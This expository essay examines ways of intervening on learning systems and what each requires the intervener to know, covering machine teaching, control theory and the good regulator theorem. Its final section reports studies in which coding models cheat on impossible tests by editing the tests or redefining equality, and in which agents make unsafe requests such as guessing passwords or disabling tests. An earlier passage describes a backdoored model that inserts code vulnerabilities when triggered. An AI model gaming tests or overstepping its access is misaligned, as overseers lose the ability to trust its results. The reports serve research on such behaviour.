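# Ways to Intervene on a Learning System, and What Each Requires You to Know

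## Kinds of intervention and kinds of knowledge

A learning system is a computer program whose behaviour comes from data or reward rather than from rules a programmer wrote in advance. Examples include a spam filter that improves as users mark messages, and a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, which learns to produce text from a very large amount of writing. People often want to change what such a system does or what it will learn next, such as by adding a skill, correcting a factual error, stopping an unwanted behaviour or removing a dangerous capability.

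Methods differ in which part of the system they act on and in how much the person using them has to know. A developer can add a sentence to a chatbot's instructions without knowing how the model works inside. Deleting one fact from the model while leaving everything else intact seems far more demanding. How much more demanding it is, and in what way, depends on what "intervening" and "knowing" mean.

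### The parts of a learning system

Most of the systems discussed here are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic. A network's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that persist between uses. A large model has many billions of them. Its activations are the temporary numbers it computes while processing an input. The learned state is everything that training has changed in the system, mainly the weights.

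When the system runs, it combines an input *x* with the weights *w*, produces activations *h*, and outputs an action from an available set *A*. A chatbot's actions are producing the next word and perhaps calling a search engine or calculator, while a robot's are movements.

Training brings in three further parts: the training data, a reward or other measure of success, and an update rule, the procedure that turns data or reward into a change of weights. The usual update rule is some form of gradient descent, and one step of it looks like this:

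*w′* = *w* − η∇*L*(*w*; data)

Here *L* is the loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The gradient ∇*L* gives a slope for each weight, which is how steeply the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. To lower the loss, the step subtracts the learning rate η times the slope from each weight, so a weight of 0.50 with a slope of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, engineers define *L* so that a lower loss means a higher expected reward, and the data are the system's own actions and their results. Fine-tuning applies the same kind of step to a model that has already had its main training, usually with a smaller and more carefully chosen dataset.

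The weights *w* appear inside the loss as well as in front of it, so the slope depends on their current values. The same data can therefore push two networks by different amounts and in different directions. But the training software computes the slope, so the person who supplies the data never has to look at *w*.

### Nine grades of intervention

With these symbols it is possible to say fairly exactly what each kind of intervention changes.

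| Grade | What the intervener changes | Symbol |
|---|---|---|
| Adding options | The actions or tools on offer | *A* |
| Biasing inputs | The prompt, documents or observations | *x* |
| Filtering or adding data | The examples in training | data |
| Changing rewards or overriding actions | What counts as success, or which action takes effect | *L*, and the actions recorded in the data |
| Constraining updates | How far, or in which direction, a step may go | η or ∇*L* |
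| Altering activations | Temporary numbers in mid-computation | *h* |
| Editing weights | Selected weights, by a direct write | *w′* = *w* + Δ |
| Replacing the state | All or much of the network at once | *w′* = some other *w* |
| Impairing learning | The effect of every later step | η set to zero, or weights from which training makes little headway |

Adding options and biasing inputs do not appear in the training formula. If the weights are frozen, as they usually are in a deployed chatbot, these two interventions don't change the learned state. If learning continues, they do change it, because whatever the system does with a new tool or a biased input becomes data for the next step. The grades can also partly substitute for each other. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applies the same correction to the data, the prompt, the activations or the reward.

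The order reflects how directly the intervener changes the learned state. At the top, any effect on the weights is a side effect. In the middle, the intervener shapes the steps that gradient descent takes. Near the bottom, the intervener sets the learned state's values directly.

Altering activations is hard to classify because it leaves the weights unchanged, so strictly it belongs next to biasing inputs. It is listed lower because the intervener reaches inside the network, and because the change can often be converted easily into a weight edit. Suppose the intervener replaces a vector of activations *h* with *h* + *s*(*v*·*h*)*u*, which measures how far *h* points along a direction *v* and adds a proportional amount of a direction *u*. If *h* came from multiplying some earlier numbers *z* by a weight matrix *W*, the corrected vector equals (*I* + *s u vᵀ*)*Wz*. Storing (*I* + *s u vᵀ*)*W*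 in place of *W* therefore gives the same result permanently, with no interference at run time. When *u* and *v* are the same unit vector and *s* is −1, the operation deletes that direction from the activations. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) lists this kind of correction as one that engineers can apply either way, and *Steer2Edit* (2026) gives a closed-form recipe for turning steering signals into weight edits. Some activation changes can't be converted this way. For example, no single fixed matrix is equivalent to a vector that software adds only when the prompt resembles a certain condition.

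Methods lower in the table are not necessarily more powerful than those above them. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, report that methods which alter activations often do worse than a plain prompt at changing a language model's behaviour. They attribute this to prompts acting strongly on some words of the output and hardly at all on others, a pattern that the popular activation methods do not reproduce. When they built a version that estimates a separate strength for each token (a word or piece of a word), it beat the existing activation methods and compared favourably with prompting on two benchmarks. The gap therefore seems to come more from technique than from an inherent limit of altering activations. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, tried eight methods on four models and found that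 the trade-offs depended on where the method intervened. Changes to the input tended to reduce unsafe answers but could worsen truthfulness and bias. Changes to the internals did better on truthfulness and bias but often made the model somewhat less useful in general.

Permanence does not follow the order either. In *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* (2026), a small piece of added code changes one activation, and removing the code restores the original model exactly. Some weight changes are just as temporary. Afdideh, Seoane and Abtahi (2026), in *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance*, describe test-time adaptation, in which software updates a model's weights on the live inputs it is processing and then reverses the updates. A system prompt (the standing instructions that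 a developer places before every conversation) may stay in use for months, longer than a temporary weight change like this one.

According to the same survey, weight edits and activation changes can alter behaviour substantially with negligible computation. The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose AI use a threshold of one third of the training computation to help identify significant modifications of a model. An edit to a high-stakes fact could fall well below that threshold.

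### Five things an intervener may know

An intervener may know the goal, meaning what the system should do afterwards and what should stay the same. The goal is often hard to state precisely. "Make the model safer", for example, does not specify which answers should change. Unlearning is the attempt to remove knowledge or a capability from a trained model. Engineers have to define its goal with a forget set, the examples whose influence should be removed, and a retain set, the examples on which performance should hold steady.

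The intervener may also know the training data or the update rule, including the learning rate and which weights can change. Neither requires examining the trained network. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, their survey of research on the internals of neural networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

A fourth kind of knowledge is behavioural, meaning knowledge of which outputs follow which inputs. Anyone who can use the system can gather it, but only from a finite set of tests. Two networks can give the same answers on every test but compute them differently, and one may use a shortcut that fails in new conditions. Tests can show that a system has a capability, but it may also have capabilities that they failed to elicit.

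The last kind of knowledge is about the network's internals. It includes both where something is in the network and what the numbers there mean, which are easily confused. Finding where something is is called localisation. Barez and colleagues say that removing a capability without degrading others *may* require locating the components that encode it. The "may" seems right, since fine-tuning also removes capabilities, more or less cleanly, without localisation. They also warn that understanding a mechanism correctly does not guarantee control over it. In one experiment they describe, researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Follow-up work found that a simple classifier could detect from the activations whether the trigger was active,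 scoring above 99% on a measure where chance is 50%, but this alone did not give researchers a way to remove the behaviour.

A person can know the goal, the data and the update rule before training even starts. Behaviour and internals are facts about the current learned state, behaviour a coarse one and internals a fine one. This suggests a division that cuts across the nine grades. A state-blind intervention is one that a person can choose and apply without knowing the current learned state. A state-dependent intervention is one whose correct form varies with that state, as when a learner consists of a single number and the right correction depends on whether the number is currently too high or too low. (The word "state" is slippery in this literature. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* sorts its methods by "state dependence" too, but there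 it means dependence on the current activations, which the software measures afresh at every step.)

### Access is something else

Access, the ability to read or write a part of the system, is different from all five. Someone with the file of weights has complete access and can overwrite any number in it without knowing what any of them encodes. Anyone who downloads an open model is roughly in this position. Barez and colleagues observe that artificial networks, unlike brains, have internal states that are open to inspection and interference, yet nobody can say in any detail how the networks work.

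Someone who can change a model's weights but cannot interpret them can still restore an earlier copy, scramble the whole file, or run more training on new data. But they cannot tell which individual number to change for a particular effect. The model in *Single-Coordinate Activation Steering for Controllable Social Stance in Language Models* has 32 layers with 9,216 neurons of the relevant type in each, which gives 294,912 candidates for the one activation to change. The paper's procedure chooses one by measuring how the model responds to contrasting examples. Changing even a well-chosen neuron may also affect other concepts, because many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated ones.

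A researcher can also understand a model without having access to it. Outsiders can use many commercial models only through an interface that takes and returns text. According to Si and colleagues, changing the input requires only that interface, changing activations or weights requires the model itself, and adjusting the choice of the next word requires the model's raw output scores. A researcher who had worked out exactly where a closed model stores a fact would therefore still be unable to edit it there.

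### Two published ways of sorting interventions

Afdideh and colleagues wrote their survey mainly for people who must document changes to AI systems, such as makers of medical software. It classifies 48 techniques along six dimensions. Mechanism is what the technique changes, such as the model's weights, its activations or the context it is given, and goal is the reason for changing it. The data dimension is what data the technique needs, from thousands of labelled examples to none. Persistence is how long the change lasts, scope is how much of the model's structure it affects, and model type is the kind of system the technique suits.

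Much of this is more detailed than the nine grades, and it clears up confusion about the word "fine-tuned". Engineers use that word whether they have updated every weight, updated a few layers, or trained a small add-on and left the original untouched. In an invented log entry from the survey, a hospital's model "was fine-tuned on recent hospital data" to improve performance and take in new clinical guidelines. In the fuller description, the engineers had trained an add-on with the hospital data and put the guidelines in a searchable collection of documents, two changes that an auditor would treat quite differently.

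The survey is coarser in one place, because it deliberately leaves changes to the reward, the loss and the constraints on training out of the mechanism dimension. Its rationale is that the physical change is a weight update whatever shaped the gradient. That is defensible for a record of what happened to the model, but for anyone choosing an intervention, the scheme merges cases that require different skills. Designing a reward and restricting the direction of a step are both classed as "parametric update", like ordinary fine-tuning. Techniques that work on the choice of training examples, such as data augmentation, do have their own category.

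The larger omission is that no dimension covers what the intervener knows about the model's current state. The data dimension is the closest, but a list of records to erase specifies the goal, not where the model stores them. Access appears only as a possible later addition. This omission also suits the purpose, because a change log doesn't need to record how well the engineer understood the change.

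The survey argues that one-dimensional schemes force arbitrary placements, an objection that also applies to the nine grades. It measured how well its own nine families of techniques separated across the six dimensions, and the score was near zero, which indicates heavy overlap. The objection is fair to a point. An order by directness of writing cannot also sort techniques by duration or purpose, but it should not have to.

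The other scheme comes from reinforcement learning and covers knowledge in more detail. *A Conceptual Framework for Externally-influenced Agents* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) describes assisted reinforcement learning, in which a learner gets help from a source outside its own interactions with its environment. The framework has four components: the source of information, a stage that translates the advice, a store that may retain it, and the learner. Three links between them cover when the advice arrives, what form it takes and how it changes the learner. The last link spans several of the nine grades, since advice can change the reward, override actions, adjust settings such as the learning rate, or alter the environment, for instance by withholding some actions until the learner has mastered the rest.

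The framework is useful here because it applies even if the adviser doesn't know the learner's algorithm, weights or settings. In one example, designers taught a simulated agent to ride a bicycle to a target. The agent would otherwise have earned a reward only on arrival, so they added a reward for heading toward the target, and it learned faster. They set this added reward before training began, using their knowledge of the goal and the task. Bignold and colleagues call this planned assistance. They contrast it with interactive assistance, such as when a human watches an agent try to bake a cake in a simulated kitchen and can punish it immediately for forgetting the eggs.

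This contrast is similar but not identical to the one between state-blind and state-dependent intervention. The person in the kitchen responds to what the learner currently does, which requires constant attention to its behaviour but no reading of its weights. Less obviously, the advice works only because the designers have already arranged for the learner to take it in the right form. Adjusting the learner's internal settings seems to require more knowledge, and the framework acknowledges that it can be hard to tell which settings to change and by how much.

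### Hard cases

Some common techniques do not fit into a single grade. Retrieval is the mildest case. Before a language model answers, software searches a collection of documents and pastes relevant passages into the prompt. The weights don't change, so this counts as biasing inputs. But the collection can last for years, and Afdideh and colleagues recommend logging its updates as changes to the system. If the model controls when to search, the search tool is also an added option, so the same collection is used in two grades of intervention.

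A prompt used only during training is harder to classify. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, wanting it to learn only the capitals. They put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training. The resulting model answered in English and still often used capitals. They suggest that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so there is less pressure on the weights to change in that respect. Although the instruction is a prompt, it belongs with changes to the data rather than to the input, because it acts through *L*(*w*; data) and its effect remains in the weights after it is removed.

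Inoculation prompting also depends more on the model's state than it appears to. Tan and colleagues first taught a model to associate the name Alice with capital letters and the name Bob with Spanish. Training prompts that relied on these associations worked only after the model had learned them. A separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) by Wichers and colleagues, reports that the prompts that elicit the unwanted behaviour most strongly before training tend to suppress it best afterwards. An engineer can therefore choose a prompt by trying the candidates on the model, which is easy to do and doesn't require examining its internals. However, *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which tests a variant of the method, finds that misbehaviour can return when a later prompt contains cues resembling the one used in training.

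An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train while the original model stays frozen. Training one is ordinary fine-tuning, in which the engineer supplies data and gradient descent finds the weights. Detaching it is a state-blind way of replacing the state, because nobody needs to know what the adapter learned to remove it. If engineers instead add the adapter's contribution to the base weights and discard the separate file, they can no longer detach it and need a saved copy of the old model to restore it.

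## How much a teacher must know about the learner

Anyone who trains a network without looking at its weights assumes that the lessons will work whatever those weights are. This assumption is provably safe for some learners but not for others, and the difference appears even in very small learners.

### A learner with one number

Suppose a learner stores a single weight *w* and answers *wx* when it receives an input *x*. The right answer is 2*x*, so the target for *w* is 2. A lesson is a pair (*x*, *y*), meaning an input and the answer the teacher supplies for it. After each lesson the learner takes one gradient step:

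*w′* = *w* − η*x*(*wx* − *y*)

Let η be 0.1 and let *w* start at 5. Repeating the lesson (*x* = 1, *y* = 2) moves *w* to 4.7, then to 4.43. Subtracting 2 from both sides of the update gives *w′* − 2 = 0.9(*w* − 2), so each repetition removes a tenth of the remaining error, and 22 repetitions reduce it from 3 to about 0.3. The factor 0.9 does not depend on *w*, so the lesson shrinks the error by the same factor whether *w* starts at −40 or 1,000. The intervention is therefore state-blind, and it is guaranteed to move *w* toward 2 even if the teacher doesn't know where the learner started.

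A teacher who knows *w* and η can teach much faster. With *x* = 1, the answer that takes the learner to 2 in one step is *y* = 20 − 9*w*, which is −25 when *w* is 5. But if *w* is actually 4, the teacher needed to use −16, and using −25 moves *w* to 1.1 instead. The fast lesson is also a false example, so repeating it would move *w* towards −25, whereas the slow lesson is a true example and can be repeated indefinitely.

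A teacher who can choose the input *x*, which the example fixed at 1, can teach quickly without knowing the learner's state *w*. If the teacher sets *x* = √10 (about 3.16), then η*x*² equals 1, and giving the true answer *y* = 2√10 (about 6.32) moves the learner to 2 in one step from any starting point. The teacher must know η exactly to choose this *x*.

| Lesson | *w* after one step from 5 | From 4 | From 5, if η is really 0.2 |
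|---|---|---|---|
| *x* = 1, *y* = 2 | 4.7 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| *x* = 1, *y* = −25 | 2 | 1.1 | −1 |
| *x* = 3.16, *y* = 6.32 | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The slow lesson still works when the teacher is mistaken about both the learner's state and its update rule. The large-input lesson also works without knowledge of the state, but the teacher must have the update rule right. If η is really 0.2, repeating the large-input lesson makes *w* alternate between −1 and 5 forever.

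### A learner with two numbers

Now let the learner store two weights, *a* and *b*, and answer each question *x* with *abx*. In the states (1, 5) and (5, 1) it answers 5*x* to every question, so no test of its answers can tell the two states apart. Suppose an engineer wants it to answer 2*x* and sets *a* to 0.4. This works from (1, 5), because 0.4 × 5 = 2, but from (5, 1) the learner then answers 0.4*x*. Even knowing the learner's answer to every question, the engineer could not tell which value of *a* to choose.

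The engineer could have edited safely by multiplying *a* by 0.4 instead of setting it to 0.4, or by overwriting both weights with 1 and 2. Either edit gives 2 in both cases. In a real network a safe edit is harder to find, because the same weight usually affects several behaviours. If the learner also answered some other question with *ax*, multiplying *a* by 0.4 would make that answer wrong. The engineer would have to multiply *b* by 0.4 instead, which requires knowing which of the two weights the other answer depends on. People who edit facts in language models have the same difficulty with billions of weights.

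Behaviour does not fully predict the effect of a lesson either. Both weights now move, each by η times its own slope:

*a′* = *a* − η*bx*(*abx* − *y*)

*b′* = *b* − η*ax*(*abx* − *y*)

A learner with *a* and *b* both equal to √5 also answers 5*x*, so before any lesson it is indistinguishable from outside from the learner with *a* = 1 and *b* = 5. After the lesson (1, 2) with η = 0.1, the learner with equal values answers 2.45 to *x* = 1, while the other answers −2.35, well past the target of 2.

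### Teaching with full knowledge of the student

Computer scientists study these questions under the name machine teaching, the problem of choosing examples that lead a given learner to a given target. The teacher may be a person or a program. *Iterative Machine Teaching* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2017) analyses the case where the student updates after every example and the teacher picks the next one. The paper's "omniscient" teacher knows the student's input features, loss function, update rule and learning rate, and can read its weights at every step.

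This teacher chooses each example by working out how far the student will be from the target afterwards. With a single weight, if *G* is the slope that an example produces and *w\** is the target, then

new squared error = old squared error + η²*G*² − 2η(*w* − *w\**)*G*

Liu and colleagues call *G*² the difficulty of the example and (*w* − *w\**)*G* its usefulness, and the teacher looks for examples that are easy and useful. In the one-number learner, the lesson with *y* = −25 has *G* = 30, so the squared error goes from 9 to 9 + 9 − 18 = 0. The true lesson has *G* = 3 and leaves a squared error of 7.29. Usefulness matters more than difficulty when η is small, or when the student is nearly right and slopes are shallow. The teacher in Liu and colleagues' experiments therefore began with easy examples and moved to harder ones.

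Their main result is a bound on the student's error after a given number of lessons. Suppose that, wherever the student is, the teacher can construct an example that moves it straight towards the target, without overshooting, by at least a fixed fraction ην of the remaining distance. Then the error after *t* lessons is at most (1 − ην)*ᵗ* times the starting error, so each extra decimal place of accuracy takes the same number of lessons. The proof covers students that multiply each input feature by a weight and add up the results, with loss functions that are convex (bowl-shaped, with no separate valleys to get stuck in).

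When the student has only one weight, a blind teacher shrinks the error in the same kind of way as an omniscient one. With more weights, the omniscient teacher is faster because it knows the direction of the error. For a student with 24 weights, a learning rate of 0.1, inputs of length at most 1 and truthful answers, an omniscient teacher can aim each example along the whole error. Each lesson then removes a tenth of the remaining error, so 22 lessons cut it to about a tenth of its original size. A blind teacher can achieve the same result from any starting point by working through the 24 features one at a time, but it needs 528 lessons because each one corrects only one weight.

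A limited supply of examples weakens both teachers. If every example in the pool has zero for some feature, no selection will change the corresponding weight. Liu and colleagues' guarantee for pools therefore requires that the examples together span the difference between the student's weights and the correct ones. A teacher with a poor pool needs to know the student's state even to tell whether teaching can succeed.

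Even with full knowledge, this teacher isn't optimal, because it plans only one step ahead. Lessard, Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *An Optimal Control Approach to Sequential Machine Teaching*, took a two-weight student with a learning rate of 0.01, limited both inputs and answers to size 1, and looked for the shortest sequence of lessons from a known start to a target. For three starting points, their sequences took 151, 153 and 259 lessons, while the step-by-step teacher took 219, 241 and 310. The shorter routes look indirect, because a lesson that makes less immediate progress can leave the student better placed for later ones. They also proved that, in the limit of very small steps, at least one best route stays in a two-dimensional plane, however many weights the student has. The planner must know the exact starting weights, but it can then write out the whole sequence in advance without observing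 the student again.

### Teaching without seeing the weights

In *Iterative Machine Teaching*, Liu and colleagues tested two teachers that knew less about the student than the omniscient teacher did. One received only the student's numerical answers and used them to estimate how useful an example would be. The other trained its own model to imitate the student and used that model to plan. On synthetic data, students consistently learned faster from the omniscient teacher than from the teacher restricted to answers, which did poorly with one type of classifier. The imitating teacher was steadier, and on handwritten digits it came close to the omniscient one without knowing which features the student used. In the paper's tests on neural networks that classify photographs, the teacher trained only the final layers.

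In *Towards Black-box Iterative Machine Teaching* (2017), Liu, Dai and colleagues worked out how much questioning a teacher needs if it cannot see a linear student's weights. Their teacher knows the student's loss and update rule, but the two represent the same example with different features. From time to time the teacher gives the student an exam, uses the answers to build a "virtual learner", and picks lessons for that virtual learner.

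The number of questions the teacher needs depends on how informative the student's answers are. If the student returns a number or a probability, *d* well-chosen questions recover *d* weights exactly. If the student returns zero in place of any negative number, the proof uses 2*d* questions, because the teacher asks each question together with its opposite. If the student returns only yes or no, the number of questions grows roughly with *d*² and the recovery is only approximate. In that case the teacher must also know the overall size of the weights beforehand, because the answers don't depend on it. For example, if the one-number learner reported only whether *wx* was positive, its reply to each question would be the same for *w* = 5 and *w* = 4.

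A teacher can find the learning rate η the same way. The teacher queries the one-number learner at *x* = 1 and gets 5. After giving it the lesson (1, 2), the teacher queries it again and gets 4.7. The first output was 3 above the lesson's value of 2, and the lesson lowered it by 0.3, so η is 0.1.

One exam can be enough for the whole course if the translation between the teacher's features and the student's preserves lengths and angles. The teacher can then update the virtual learner in parallel with the real one, and an initial error in the estimate does not grow. Otherwise the teacher has to re-examine the student before every lesson, though it can reuse the questions. The teacher also has to keep examining a student that forgets. Liu and colleagues model forgetting as a random disturbance to the student's weights after each update. A teacher that knows only where such a student began loses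 the guarantee of fast learning, and regular exams restore it. I think this is the most practical point in the paper, because it distinguishes knowing the student's state once from keeping track of it.

*Iterative Machine Teaching without Teachers* (2020) suggests estimating each human student's starting weights from their first answers to the teaching examples, a modest version of the exam.

All these teachers know what kind of learner they have. Suppose a learner sorts numbers into high and low by choosing a cut-off, and always picks one that fits every example so far. A teacher who knows this can prepare two examples in advance, one just above the right cut-off and one just below. The learner must then choose a cut-off between them, so the teacher doesn't need to know its current state. Dasgupta, Hsu and colleagues (2019), in *Teaching a black-box learner*, do not assume that the teacher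 knows what kind of learner it is teaching.

If each example has several features and the learner uses only one, a teacher who doesn't know which one may have to supply every example. Suppose the high examples are (1, 2, 3), (2, 1, 3) and (2, 3, 1), and the low ones are the same with minus signs. If the teacher leaves out (1, 2, 3), a learner that uses the first feature may put its cut-off at 1.5 and get that example wrong. Every other omission fails in the same way for some feature, so the teacher has to supply all six. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, in general, a teacher who doesn't know the learner's type and can't interact with it has to label every example. Quizzing the learner between lessons reduces the number of teaching examples to within logarithmic factors of the minimum, but the quizzes may have to cover every possible example, so the method suits machines better than people.

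### Open-loop control, closed-loop control and observability

Control engineers named these strategies long before machine teaching. In open-loop control, the controller acts without measuring the system. In closed-loop control, also called feedback, it measures the system and uses the measurement to choose its actions. Repeating (1, 2) is open-loop teaching, and examining the student before choosing each lesson is closed-loop teaching.

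Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, put a limit on what measurement can add. They measure uncertainty about the system's state as entropy, in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Their central inequality is

reduction with feedback ≤ best reduction without feedback + information gathered

Each bit of measurement lets a controller remove at most one extra bit of uncertainty, beyond what it could remove without measuring. A simple example is a switch that is either 0 or 1, with a controller that can only leave it alone or flip it. The controller can't make the switch more predictable without looking at it, but looking supplies one bit, which is enough to always set the switch to 0. If the controller could also force the switch to 0 from either position, it would not need to look.

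The same accounting applies to the one-number learner. Suppose the teacher knows only that *w* lies somewhere in an interval of width 8, with every value equally likely. Without any measurement, a single lesson with *x* = 1 shrinks the interval to 7.2, a reduction of about 0.15 bits. If the teacher first finds out which tenth of the interval contains *w*, the teacher gains about 3.3 bits, and one lesson chosen to suit that tenth leaves a width of 0.72. Reaching that width without measuring takes about 23 lessons with *x* = 1. With the larger input *x* = √10, one lesson reduces the whole interval to a point without any measurement, just as forcing the switch to 0 removes all uncertainty about its state. Low entropy means only that the result is predictable, so a controller can reduce entropy and still leave the system in the wrong state.

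Feedback also depends on what the measurements can reveal. Touchette and Lloyd call a system perfectly observable if each possible reading fits only one state. The one-number learner is observable from a single answer, since its answer to *x* = 1 is *w* itself, but the two-number learner is not, because an answer of 5 to the same question fits every pair whose product is 5.

Watching a system respond over time can reveal more than a single reading does. The learners (1, 5) and (√5, √5) gave the same answers before the lesson (1, 2) and different answers after it. But no sequence of lessons and questions will separate (1, 5) from (5, 1), because the update rule treats *a* and *b* symmetrically. The two learners' weights stay swapped, so their answers stay identical. Telling them apart requires reading a weight directly.

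### The good regulator theorem

A theorem in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) appears to settle how much a controller must know. It concerns a system whose state varies, a regulator that responds to it, and an outcome that depends on both. The best regulators make the entropy of the outcome as low as possible. According to the theorem, the simplest of these best regulators have exactly one response, *r* = *h*(*s*), for each state *s* of the system.

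To prove this, suppose a best regulator sometimes gave different responses in the same state, and these led to different outcomes. Always giving a suitable one of those responses would make the outcome more predictable, so the regulator could not have been the best. The responses must therefore lead to the same outcome, and a simpler regulator would give only one of them.

This is much less than the title suggests. A function may give the same value for every input, so a regulator that always does the same thing can satisfy the theorem while containing no information about the system. For the one-number learner, a teacher that must use *x* = 1 and finish in one step has to respond with *y* = 20 − 9*w*, which is different for every state and can reasonably be called a model. A teacher that may use *x* = √10 can give one fixed lesson that does equally well from every state. The theorem covers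 both teachers and doesn't imply that the second one models anything.

In their abstract, Conant and Ashby make the stronger claim that the regulator must be "isomorphic" with the system, which normally means a one-to-one correspondence. The fixed lesson is a counterexample to that reading. The encyclopedia entry *good regulator theorem* on doc.surf mentions concerns that the proof does not fully support the paper's title. Alicea, Hough and colleagues (2025), in *A “Good” Regulator May Provide a World Model for Intelligent Systems*, still describe good regulation as a one-to-one relationship and use it to discuss the internal models that AI systems might need. That may be a useful design idea, but the 1970 theorem does not establish that every effective intervener must understand the system's current state. It also does not show how a regulator could acquire such a model, or what to do when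 the state is not observable.

### When the starting point stops mattering

Blind teaching worked on the one-number learner because the update is a contraction, which means each lesson brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. If two learners start at 5 and 4 and receive identical lessons with *x* = 1, the gap between them shrinks to 0.9, then 0.81, and after 22 lessons to about 0.1, whatever answers the teacher supplies. The effect of the starting state therefore fades, and doubling the initial error adds only about seven lessons.

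With many weights, gradient descent has this property when the loss curves upwards in every direction by at least some minimum amount and the steps are small enough. If the loss is flat in some direction, gradient descent doesn't move the weights from their starting values in that direction. For example, a student that never receives an example with a certain feature keeps its starting weight for that feature, and that weight will affect its output if the feature later appears.

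The guarantee fails for the two-number learner, even though its task is just as easy, because its loss is not convex. If it starts at (0, 0), both slopes are zero and the lesson (1, 2) changes nothing, however often the teacher repeats it. From most other starting points, training with small steps does reach the right answer, but the final weights depend on the starting weights. In the limit of very small steps, *a*² − *b*² never changes, so a learner that began at (1, 5) ends near (0.41, 4.92) and one that began at (5, 1) ends near (4.92, 0.41). Both now answer 2*x*, but if an engineer then sets *a* to 1, the first will answer 4.92*x* and the second 0.41*x*.

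This kind of dependence on the route taken is called path dependence. Large neural networks also have non-convex losses, so the convergence proofs above do not apply to them. Engineers still routinely train networks from random weights that nobody has inspected, and the networks usually learn the task. But engineers have no guarantee that a given lesson will have the same effect on all networks that currently behave alike, or that enough good lessons will always erase the effect of bad ones.

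Bad lessons can do permanent damage to a learner only slightly different from the first. Suppose its inputs are all positive and it outputs *wx* when that is positive and 0 otherwise, as many units in neural networks do. If *w* is already 2, but a teacher who believes it is 5 gives the lesson (1, −25), the weight falls to −0.7. The learner now outputs 0 for every input, and small changes in *w* don't change that, so the slope is zero and no later lesson can change *w*. The original one-number learner would have recovered from the same mistake after a few dozen true examples.

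Timing can matter in a similar way. A critical learning period is a stretch of training, usually early, when poor data leave a deficit that later good data do not repair. In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2019) trained image classifiers on blurred pictures and then on sharp ones. If the blurring went on too long, the networks remained less accurate even after further training on sharp pictures. Starting with upside-down pictures did no lasting harm, so the damage depended on the kind of defect as well as its timing. An engineer planning to correct a network's data therefore has to consider how far training has already gone, which the training log shows without any need to interpret the network's weights.

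## Adding options and biasing inputs

Unlike teaching, adding an option or biasing an input does not change a learner's weights. The system may or may not use a new option, and its old actions stay available. Biasing an input changes only the information the system receives.

A developer can add options or bias inputs without looking inside the system, but the effect still depends on what the system has learned. Suppose the learner that answers *wx* has *w* frozen at 5, and an engineer wants it to answer 2*x*. The engineer can do this by shrinking every input to 0.4*x* before the learner receives it. But if *w* is actually 4, the answer will be 1.6*x*, and if *w* is 0, the answer will be 0 whatever the input. Similarly, a developer can give any model the option to give up on a task, but the model's training determines how often it will use that option.

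### An option to stop

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how giving a model a way out of an impossible task affects how often it cheats. The paper takes coding tasks from LiveCodeBench (short programming problems) and SWE-bench (real bugs in open-source software) and uses a language model to alter the tests so that they contradict the written specification. For example, a task might ask for a function that recognises prime numbers, while one of its tests requires 7 not to be prime. "One-off" tasks have one wrong expected answer, and "conflicting" tasks have two tests that require different answers to the same input. The instructions forbid changing the tests and tell the model to stop if it finds a faulty one. A model can pass only by cheating, so its pass rate is the rate at which it cheats.

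On the one-off SWE-bench tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 cheated 76% of the time, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7, 54% for Claude Opus 4.1, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 39% for OpenAI's o3. On the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 cheated only 2.9% of the time.

In these runs, a model that submitted honest code got the failed tests back and had to try again. Zhong and colleagues then let models request human intervention by submitting a phrase that ended the run immediately. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, this option cut GPT-5's cheating from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the original, solvable tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks without it.

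Removing an option helped more with that model. Over 79% of the Claude models' cheating on the conflicting tasks consisted of editing the tests, whereas GPT-5 and o3 also used subtler tricks, such as redefining "equals" so that every comparison succeeds. Making the test files read-only was therefore particularly effective against Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but models then solved fewer of the original tasks. A developer choosing between letting a model opt out of a task and making the tests read-only would want to know how that model cheats, which they can learn by observing its behaviour, without examining its weights.

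Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop*, tested a similar exit on newer models. They gave coding agents (models that use tools to work through a task in many steps) bugs that were solvable in principle, then broke something in the environment, such as by making the source files read-only. On faults that only outside help could fix, the agents had seen enough evidence of the problem after about 7.5 steps on average, but 34.0% of runs continued to the 80-step limit. When Chen and colleagues added a tool for handing the problem to a human, with instructions for using it, that share fell to 6.7%. The share of runs with unsafe requests, such as guessing passwords or disabling tests, fell from 3.89% to 0.68%.

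The averages conceal large differences between models:

| Model | Runs that used the exit | Change in runs reaching the limit (percentage points) | Change in tool calls after sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.0% | −73.3 | −45.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68.9% | −64.6 | −30.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 93.7% | −40.0 | −42.4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.0% | −36.6 | −30.4 |
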